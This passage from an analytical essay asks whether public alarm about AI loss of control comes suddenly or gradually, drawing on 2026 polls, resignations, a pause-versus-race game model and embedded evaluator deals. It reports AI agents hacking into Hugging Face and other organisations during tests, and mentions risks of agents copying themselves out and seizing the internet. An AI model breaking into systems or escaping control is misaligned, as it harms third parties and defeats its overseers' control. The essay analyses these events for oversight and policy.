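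Even so, these answers are weak evidence that the public would ignore a disaster. They come from 11 people, and they concern extinction or collapse by 2100, not loss of control or support for regulation. A sceptic might want strict controls after a deadly incident and still think extinction very unlikely, and some of these sceptics said even a 1% risk was high. Participants may also have expected a disaster to prompt a response that made later catastrophe less likely, which could explain why the worried experts' estimate falls to 17% in the second version. And a finding by evaluators, without any deaths, would raise the sceptics' median estimate tenfold.

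### What a warning shot would have to do

A single incident would have to meet a demanding set of conditions to produce an effective response:

- It actually happens.
- It happens early enough for people to prevent something worse.
- It makes a vivid impression.
- Its effects come quickly, before people can get used to them.
- It surprises the people whose minds need to change.
- They blame AI for it, rightly or wrongly.
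- It makes them want to restrain AI development, not speed it up.
- Advocates have a workable policy ready.

If each of the eight conditions independently had an 80% chance of being met, all of them would hold only 17% of the time. But the conditions are linked. For example, a vivid event is also more likely to be a surprise. The true figure could therefore be considerably higher.

A pandemic that someone started with help from AI would be vivid and sudden, but hard to attribute. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus might carry no trace of an AI system's advice. Governments might also respond by spending more on AI for medicine. Armed robots, by contrast, are easy to recognize, but armies and police forces have introduced them in stages, which gives people time to get used to them.

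The public reaction to a cyberattack depends heavily on what people experience. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression on non-specialists. In 2021 a ransom attack led Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, to suspend operations. The attackers did no physical damage, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House became involved. An AI-driven attack on that scale would attract attention, but people might see it mainly as a reason to buy AI defences.

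Past warnings about other technologies suggest the list is useful but too strict. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) compares the harm from several events with the policies that followed.

| Event | Harm | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Too small to measure | Stricter safety rules, and no new American plants started for decades |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Significant across a region | A 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible |
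| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Catastrophic locally | European opinion turned against nuclear power, and Italy closed its plants |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | None | Opposition to genetically modified organisms rose in many European countries |
| COVID-19, possibly from a laboratory, 2019 | Millions of deaths | No significant change in policy on risky virus research |

The harm an event causes is a poor guide to the response. An event can prompt a response without being a complete surprise, since scientists had predicted the loss of ozone. People can also become alarmed about the wrong danger, as Dolly the cloned sheep had little to do with the genetically modified crops that Europeans turned against. Three Mile Island reinforced an existing trend, because regulators were already tightening the rules and companies had already cancelled many planned plants. AI Impacts chose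 events that activists had used successfully or at least prominently, and studied some less thoroughly than others, so its list cannot show how often incidents lead to action.

The conditions also apply to one incident at a time. Several incidents that each failed to meet them could together still produce a response, as the gradual account predicts.

### What each view predicts

Each view implies a different pattern in opinion polls, in what insiders say and in what governments do.

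| | Sudden recognition | Gradual recognition | No recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | Anonymous worry exceeds open concern, which then jumps within weeks of a public event | Many small rises, most of which last | Concern rises after incidents and fades within months |
| Insiders' statements | Few named warnings despite private doubts, then many at once, including from moderates | More warnings each year, from increasingly senior people | Isolated critics leave and few follow, while companies call each incident a fixed bug |
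| Official acts | Little action for years, then emergency measures in several countries | Reporting duties first, then testing, then binding limits | Speeches, voluntary promises and spending on AI defences |

Researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as sudden. Suppose open concern rises by 30 percentage points over five years. An even pace would be 1.5 points a quarter, so a 15-point rise in one quarter would be evidence of sudden recognition. If concern returned to its old level within a year of each major incident, that would be evidence that recognition was not occurring.

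Pollsters would also have to repeat exactly the same question, because a change of wording between polls could look like a sudden shift in opinion. Yudkowsky cites a survey that asked some AI researchers when machines could fully automate all occupations and others when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two questions are almost equivalent, but the researchers gave a 50% chance of the first within 121 years and of the second within 44 years.

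Polls cannot distinguish the late recognition Yudkowsky expects from no recognition at all until it is too late to matter, because people would keep disagreeing in either case. A jump in concern would not prove that people had been waiting for one another to speak out, unless pollsters had also measured their thresholds for doing so beforehand.

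## What changed suddenly in 2026 and what did not

In September 2026, alarm about AI escaping human control spread across the United States within days, although people had not lost control of AI in general. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts advised on and which The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* cites, found early signs of some relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The year is only a partial test of whether recognition comes suddenly, gradually or not at all, because people were reacting to warning shots and might react differently if AI systems were really beyond correction.

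### From July to September

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI attributed the intrusion to several models, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it was still testing. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August. Some observers pointed out that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

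Also in July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10% and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Colleagues who still worked there backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Another safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". That Saturday,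 according to The Korea Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He warned that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing the internet within a year, and perhaps within six months.

### Attention

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, but its argument was old, and several of the people who had made it before were better known than Coxon. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and his post reached about 1 million views in two days. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

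View counts are a poor measure of attention, because someone who scrolls past a post three times may be counted three times. Other measures tracked things people chose to do. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, that views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold and set a record for the article. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sold more books on the Wednesday after Coxon's announcement than he usually sells in a week.

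The Journal called that week a "tipping point" in a backlash that had been building for months. Its evidence is mostly anecdotal. Two parents questioned Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, at his daughter's hockey game, and members of a Miami Bible study group asked their minister about AI. A reporter looking for such scenes that week would almost certainly have found some, but one remark fits the theory of public signals well. A worship leader told the minister that the worry felt different because "it's everywhere in the press now" and no longer isolated. The worship leader could assume that everyone else in the room had heard the same news.

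People who spoke up could still seem odd to their friends. When Patrece Lucas, a counsellor in Detroit, sent her friends a television interview with Coxon, a few agreed with her, but others, she said, "think I'm the weird friend".

### Public opinion

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026. Among conservatives, it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Readings from between those dates are needed to tell whether concern among liberals rose steadily or jumped in the last week.

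YouGov has asked the general American public the same question several times. It surveyed 20,810 adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reports the result for late 2024. YouGov reports the results for March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) reports the result for spring 2026.

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race |
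|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points and then rose by nine before the break-ins of July 2026. By this measure, Americans in the spring of 2026 were about as worried as they had been three years earlier. The later polls each have a margin of error of about four points, so the smaller changes may be noise, but the nine-point rise is probably real. Six of those points came in a single quarter of 2025, when there was nothing like the alarm of September 2026.

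Spread evenly, the 19-point rise among liberals would be about one and a half points a quarter, but some of it probably came before the summer. In the spring 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. If liberals were then about as concerned as Democrats, roughly half their rise had already happened, and the other nine points came in less than six months. That is a guess, because liberals and Democrats only partly overlap. A rise of nine points in two quarters would be quick, but well short of the 15 points in one quarter suggested earlier as a mark of sudden recognition.

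Later in September, 73% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A less publicized result from the same poll is more useful for judging change: 53% said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The Quinnipiac University Poll's March report, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), had already found views souring. Fear of extinction could have risen in September without changing people's views of AI in daily life, but the stability of those views counts against a general collapse of confidence in AI that month.

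Other pollsters asked their own questions about extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken before the summer. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the week after Coxon's resignation. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers a poll that ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos published in October.

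| Poll in 2026 | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% |
| Jain, 29 May–3 June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
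| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Differences in wording alone could explain why the figures in the last column nearly triple over the summer and then fall by more than half in October, so they don't necessarily reflect changes in fear. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might be very concerned about it and call it a moderate risk, but would not call it likely or high.

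Chapman University's annual survey of American fears is similarly easy to misread as a sign of sudden change. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported in October that fears about AI had entered the top ten for the first time, with AI harming the political process third and AI hurting the economy seventh. But interviewers gathered the answers in April, five months before Coxon resigned. The survey had also never asked about these fears before, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, so neither could have made an earlier list. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* is better evidence of a gradual change. It found in June 2026 that concern had grown over the years and was still rising among young adults.

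Many of these people worried more about other dangers from AI than about loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a YouGov poll from 16 to 18 September, found the same order. In the October poll, extinction ranked below other dangers. 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. A Russian poll in November asked directly about control, and Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 18% of respondents called fears of AI slipping out of human control definitely justified and 41% fairly justified.

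Whether worry followed party lines also depends on the question. CBS News found that views did not closely follow partisanship. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found in the same week that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Democrats and Republicans had differed little in the spring, which suggests that part of the difference between left and right was recent.

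### What silence meant before September

Jain's poll may also help explain why alarm had been so quiet. In it, 27% of voters thought AI would probably lead to human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, a quarter of the electorate, did not name AI as a top-two issue.

This looks like the gap between private belief and public behaviour in Kuran's theory, but people who falsify their preferences hide a worry that matters to them. These voters had little reason to pretend in a poll, and they still ranked AI low. Perhaps they thought extinction was too distant to vote on, or that no politician could prevent it. Hearing that others were worried too might have made the subject seem worth raising to such people, even if it didn't change their estimate of the danger.

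AI company staff fit Kuran's account better, since they risk jobs and friendships by speaking. The July letter may have worked like a show of hands in Chwe's account, because every signatory could see that more than a thousand others had signed. That could have made it easier for Hubinger and his colleagues to support Coxon in September, though there is no direct evidence that it did. The letter also asked only for ways to pace development, so signing it did not commit anyone to Coxon's estimate of extinction.

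### Officials

Some politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development; The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes the legislation as a ban on developing artificial superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

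Statements like these carry more weight when they come from people who were not already campaigning, much as moderates in a crowd mattered more than extremists in Lohmann's account of Leipzig. Gottheimer had introduced bills on AI oversight before Coxon resigned, so his alarm was not very surprising. Cruz's remark is more informative because the leader of his party was playing down the danger.

On 13 September President Trump dismissed the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted that some regulation was necessary. Axios (2026) reported his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. He opposed Sanders's proposal, arguing that America should lead the AI race. He met technology executives in September and announced that they would police themselves, yet by the time of the October poll he had called warnings about AI a "hoax".

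His voters gave him little reason to change course, since they were nearly evenly divided, with 44% for pausing AI development and 40% for continuing it. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* adds that almost half thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

Elsewhere, official recognition came unevenly and at different times, even where the public held fairly similar views. Xi Jinping had warned at a conference in July, before most people had heard of Coxon, that AI must be kept from evading human control. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, supported a more cautious approach to the most powerful models in a speech to the European Parliament. The Politico poll found that between 45% and 51% of respondents favoured a pause in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United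 States.

### People who were not persuaded

Two days after Coxon's announcement, Sean Byrnes, an investor who coaches executives, spoke to about a dozen chief executives at a Bay Area event. None took seriously the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Byrnes said executives see AI's mistakes up close, so existential fears seem far-fetched to them.

Two surveys, which asked about different harms, give little support to the idea that familiarity with AI reliably calms or alarms people. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In Chapman's 2026 survey, by contrast, 46% of weekly users were afraid of AI harming politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it.

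Other businesses took the incidents seriously as a security problem. Rakesh Shah of Quest Software, a cybersecurity company, said his customers had begun preparing to be hacked instead of assuming it wouldn't happen. Erez Kaminski, whose company sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, where a mistake could mean an injection with the wrong drug, said about half his customers had raised worries about AI that week. These are reasonable responses to the Hugging Face break-in, and a company can respond this way without believing that anyone is about to lose control of AI.

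The Journal's report also describes the view that AI will lead to human extinction as a "fringe opinion" among industry experts. Experts can reject that view and still be very concerned about the risk. Coxon himself gave extinction a 10% chance, and Hinton put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. In 2023 more than 350 researchers and executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Experts did not agree on how likely such a catastrophe was or when it might come.

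### Why September?

One explanation is that people had learned something new. When Sharma resigned in February, nobody could point to an AI system that had broken into another company, and by September there were several. Outsiders also learned from Hubinger's statement what a serving head of safety research thought of his employer's plans. But this does not explain why the great surge of attention came two months after the break-ins became public in July, and after a resignation that added no new incident. The July news may have been necessary but not sufficient for the surge, just as a bank's losses may not cause a run until a public event prompts depositors to withdraw their money.

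Lichtenberg gives more weight to a backlash unrelated to extinction. Public opinion turned against data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, in February and March 2026. By September, polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov had both found at least 71% of Americans opposed to one in their own area. People annoyed about electricity bills may have been more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, which fits this idea, but general pessimism could explain the finding equally well.

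He also considers what Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it more. This can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. On this view, Coxon's reach owed much to accidents, such as who shared his post first, and is no evidence that he was more credible than Leike or Hinton. Some coverage did exaggerate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on the Politico poll, in which 37% of respondents thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so. Reaching a majority requires adding the 26% who called the risk moderate, and many people are not terrified by moderate risks.

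Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry suggested that nonprofits concerned with AI risk had worked with Coxon on his exit and amplified his comments to win favourable regulation. They cited past ties between such groups and staff at AI companies. Coxon said he had consulted others who had left for similar reasons but that the decision was his own. He told the Journal that a response of this size "is not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture".

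Organised persuasion was under way by August, when the research firm Engagious (2026) was testing messages about catastrophic AI risk. In its first round, an argument based on warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. This split suggests that campaigners had not found a message that worked on everyone. It resembles YouGov's September figures, but the resemblance doesn't show a link between the firm and Coxon. Many Americans seem to have taken the warnings at face value. In the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity believed what they said, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important.

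A campaign could have helped prepare the post even if it couldn't make strangers share it, so Coxon's denial and his critics' suspicion could both be partly right. The best-supported explanation combines the July incidents, an audience that already distrusted the industry, and a public event that everyone saw at once. Because these coincided in a single episode, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. The same is true of the causes of the fast bank runs of March 2023.

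### How well the predictions did, and whether the alarm lasted

Sudden recognition describes attention in September well. It also partly describes AI company staff, many of whom spoke up, including senior people. Gradual recognition fits public opinion better. Concern was already recovering in 2025, and the clearest comparison between March and September shows little change. The rise in concern among liberals may have sped up in 2026, but concern among conservatives stayed flat, as one would expect if AI risk was becoming a partisan issue. Trump's response fits the prediction of no recognition, but the responses of members of Congress and foreign leaders who took the warnings seriously do not.

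The figures on attention all come from the first days after Coxon's resignation, so they cannot show whether people kept reading and talking about the danger. The polls in October and November found that many people still thought the danger was real, but each was worded differently, so they cannot be used to measure whether that belief had risen or fallen since September.

In an earlier wave of concern in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and public warnings from scientists, YouGov (2023) recorded a sudden ten-point rise in the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. In the United States, concern was at 46% that April and still at 43% in November, but it had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. Anyone who checked after only seven months would have concluded that the worry had lasted.

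## Whether a sudden shift helps or hinders a coordinated response

Depositors in a bank run coordinate on withdrawing their money, which leaves them worse off as a group. If AI developers coordinated on slowing down and safety research caught up, they would protect themselves and everyone else. Both outcomes depend on what each party expects the others to do, so the same sudden shift in belief can trigger either one. After a public alarm, a developer may expect its rivals to slow down, or to rush ahead before governments stop them.

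### Pausing or racing

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a developer gains 3 by pausing if its rivals pause too, and loses 2 if it pauses and they carry on. If everyone races, nobody gains anything. If it races while its rivals pause, it gains 1. When the developer puts the chance of its rivals pausing at p, pausing is worth

3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

and racing is worth p, so pausing is better once p is above 50%. Everyone pausing and everyone racing are both equilibria, like calm and panic in Diamond and Dybvig's bank. A public event that raised every developer's estimate from 40% to 60% would turn a race into a pause, and one that lowered it from 60% to 40% would do the reverse.

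Much depends on the gain from racing alone. If that gain is t, a developer pauses only when p is above 2/(5 − t).

| Gain from racing while rivals pause | A developer pauses if it thinks its rivals are |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% likely to pause |
| 2 | more than 67% likely to pause |
| 2.5 | more than 80% likely to pause |
| 4 | no estimate is high enough |

If the gain is 4, a developer does better by racing even if it knows its rivals will pause. They can all work this out, so they all race and gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 if all had paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An alarm that changes only what developers expect of one another cannot stop them from racing.

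An alarm might still help by changing the payoffs. A developer that came to fear its own systems might put the gain from racing alone at 2 instead of 4, and would then pause if it was confident enough about its rivals. But most of the damage from an uncontrolled system would fall on other people, so a developer's fear for itself may not lower the gain enough. In that case somebody has to enforce the pause. If inspectors caught half of the developers that broke it, a penalty of 6 would average 3 per violator and reduce the gain from 4 to 1. If they caught one in ten, the penalty would have to be 30 to have the same effect.

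Depositors don't face this temptation, because a patient depositor who expects the others to wait does best to wait too. Patient depositors therefore keep waiting as long as they expect each other to.

A pause is also harder to complete than a run. A run can break a bank even if only some depositors join it, but one determined rival can spoil a pause. A developer with five rivals that decide independently would have to think each one about 87% likely to pause for the chance of all five pausing to reach 50%. A pause also has to last for months, while a run is over in days, so a jump in expectations might start a pause but something else would have to sustain it. If each of the five rivals had a 1% chance of giving up in any week, the chance that all of them were still pausing after half a year would be only 27%.

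Nobody has measured which row of the table describes the AI industry. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, claim that most leading AI companies would gladly slow down a bit and accept government oversight with real powers if their rivals did. That would put the gain from racing alone near the top of the table, where assurance is enough. But they also write that the White House or Congress has to force the companies to do so, which suggests a figure nearer the bottom. Their evidence comes from conversations with hundreds of people who build or regulate AI, and companies have an incentive to tell journalists that they would cooperate if their rivals did.

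### What a sudden alarm makes possible

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive proposed a plan for slowing down AI development. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He thought that spending an extra year or two studying current models before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

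His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Altman added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. If so, OpenAI's leaders had been considering a slower pace privately but endorsed it publicly only after a rival did, much like the silent colleagues in Chwe's account of common knowledge.

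By posting their intentions publicly, the chief executives may also have given one another some assurance that they could not safely have sought in a private meeting. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter laboratories from testing models together or sharing safety information even when this would clearly help. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that the same law might prevent a coordinated pause. Public posts require no signed agreement, but the assurance they give is limited because executives can easily go back on them.

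They also differed in what they endorsed. Amodei and Altman both said that pacing did not mean halting. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. A developer that withholds its best model but uses it to build the next one has not slowed down in the way Amodei meant.

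Sudden alarm can also create an opportunity for legislation, which the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window. In his account, governments act when attention to a problem, a workable proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, and the window may close before anyone has a proposal ready. Thomas Birkland, who studied what he called focusing events, found that American disasters changed policy more when organised groups of experts were already pressing for a particular remedy. On this view, a sudden shift is most useful to people who have already drafted a proposal.

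September brought only a partial opening for AI rules in Washington. House Democrats demanded that Congress cancel a planned recess to pass them, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, but Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry could regulate itself. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive government response that month.

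It opened wider in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question does not separate people who fear losing control of AI from people who object to a data centre nearby. Even so, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety. The caucus is as much preparation for the next alarm as a reaction to the last one, since it is meant to investigate AI malfunctions quickly and tell Congress what caused them.

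People can speak more freely once others have spoken. The Israeli news site Ynet reported that in interviews that weekend, Altman called even a 10% risk of catastrophe unacceptable and said safety standards were not mature enough for OpenAI to push capabilities far beyond their current level. He might have struggled to say this to investors a month earlier. But in late November, according to VandeHei and Allen, President Trump's top cybersecurity officials agreed that the situation demanded fast action by both parties but still said so only in private.

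### How alarm can get in the way

VandeHei and Allen want Americans to act before a disaster such as an attack on the electricity grid or a pathogen released in a school. If the country waits, they argue, "We'll panic and make rushed, emotional decisions and bad policies." The September alarm, which involved no deaths, is a mild example. Senator John Kennedy proposed requiring a "kill switch" in every AI model. A kill switch is easy to explain to voters but would do little about a system that behaves well until it has copied itself elsewhere. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) concludes that the order changes very little for most companies in the near future.

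A policy made after a crisis can also achieve its aim and leave another problem in place. American deposit insurance, a response to the bank failures of the Depression, ended most runs. But without a run, an insolvent bank can stay open longer, because supervisors tend to close such banks late.

Developers may also hurry if they expect limits. If a company expects rules to restrict large training runs from January, it has a reason to finish one in December, especially if the rules will let companies keep what they have already built. There is little sign of this in 2026 so far. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI itself, so the finding does not show that the company was rushing to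 finish before rules arrived.

The incentive to hurry is plainer between countries. Trump said that "whoever wins with AI wins", which puts a very high value on racing while others pause. Amodei also does not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States. He supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called his plan a Cold War tactic meant to hold China back. A Chinese official who agrees has no reason to expect an American pause to treat both sides equally.

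Alarm also discourages companies from being open, since they have a reason to report fewer incidents if each report brings new demands from politicians. Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They were worried about trade secrets, a legitimate concern. But the same facts can be both commercially sensitive and necessary for judging the danger, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is protecting trade secrets or hiding a risk.

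Much of the resistance to the September proposals came from distrust of the people making them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition was making AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The conservative magazine National Review was suspicious for much the same reason, since leading firms can benefit from rules that preserve their lead. Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, supported embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of organisations to control oversight.

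David Sacks, a senior technology adviser to Trump, told the companies that if they really wanted to slow down, they should do so without asking permission. This ignores what a company would lose by pausing alone, which is why Amodei wants coordination. But the challenge partly works as a test of sincerity. A worried company and a company that wants to shut out smaller rivals would both ask for regulation, so an observer learns little about a company's motives from that request, and more if the company slows down even though it would lose by doing so. Altman partly agreed with Sacks, saying that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption, although they would need Washington's help to coordinate with other countries.

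An alarm that seems false makes the next one less effective. If the swarm of agents that Amodei warned of has not appeared by September 2027, critics can call the warning false, even if the evaluators and delays that followed it prevented the swarm. American concern about extinction had already faded once, after the wave of 2023. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause that year made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. On his account, that alarm used up public attention before a pause could have achieved much.

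### What had happened by early December

Anthropic acted first on evaluators. By 15 October, about a month after Amodei's essay, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators had less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit checking the chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report, needed approval to publish.

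OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, two months after Altman's promise. One of them, Apollo Research, was to place a team of six inside the company for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but judges that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. That seems a fair reading of the terms, although OpenAI described this as a first phase and may extend it.

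The companies also paused some work. OpenAI had stopped much of its development for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face break-in, and used the time to strengthen its defences. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. The company said no particular incident had prompted the decision. It moved technical staff to safety and security work, paused the general release of new advanced models, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

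Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks is less substantial compared with the pace METR measured. A company that stopped for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

Companies sometimes imply that pausing alone would be ruinous. Anthropic's delay is slight evidence against this, because investors did not treat it as a disaster. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so investors could react to the delay immediately by selling them. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a newly listed company cannot establish that the delay cost nothing, and the price may have risen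 for other reasons.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied the delay, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, and limits on recursive self-improvement and the general pace of development. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leader renewed his own call for tighter rules the same day, and that both men cited their companies' recent decisions to hold models back.

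The White House produced a joint commitment much faster than Congress could have passed a law. Seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each signatory agreed to monitor its models in training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

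Officials and the signatories did not set dates for much of this until 3 December. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They would only "aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date. None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company develops AI.

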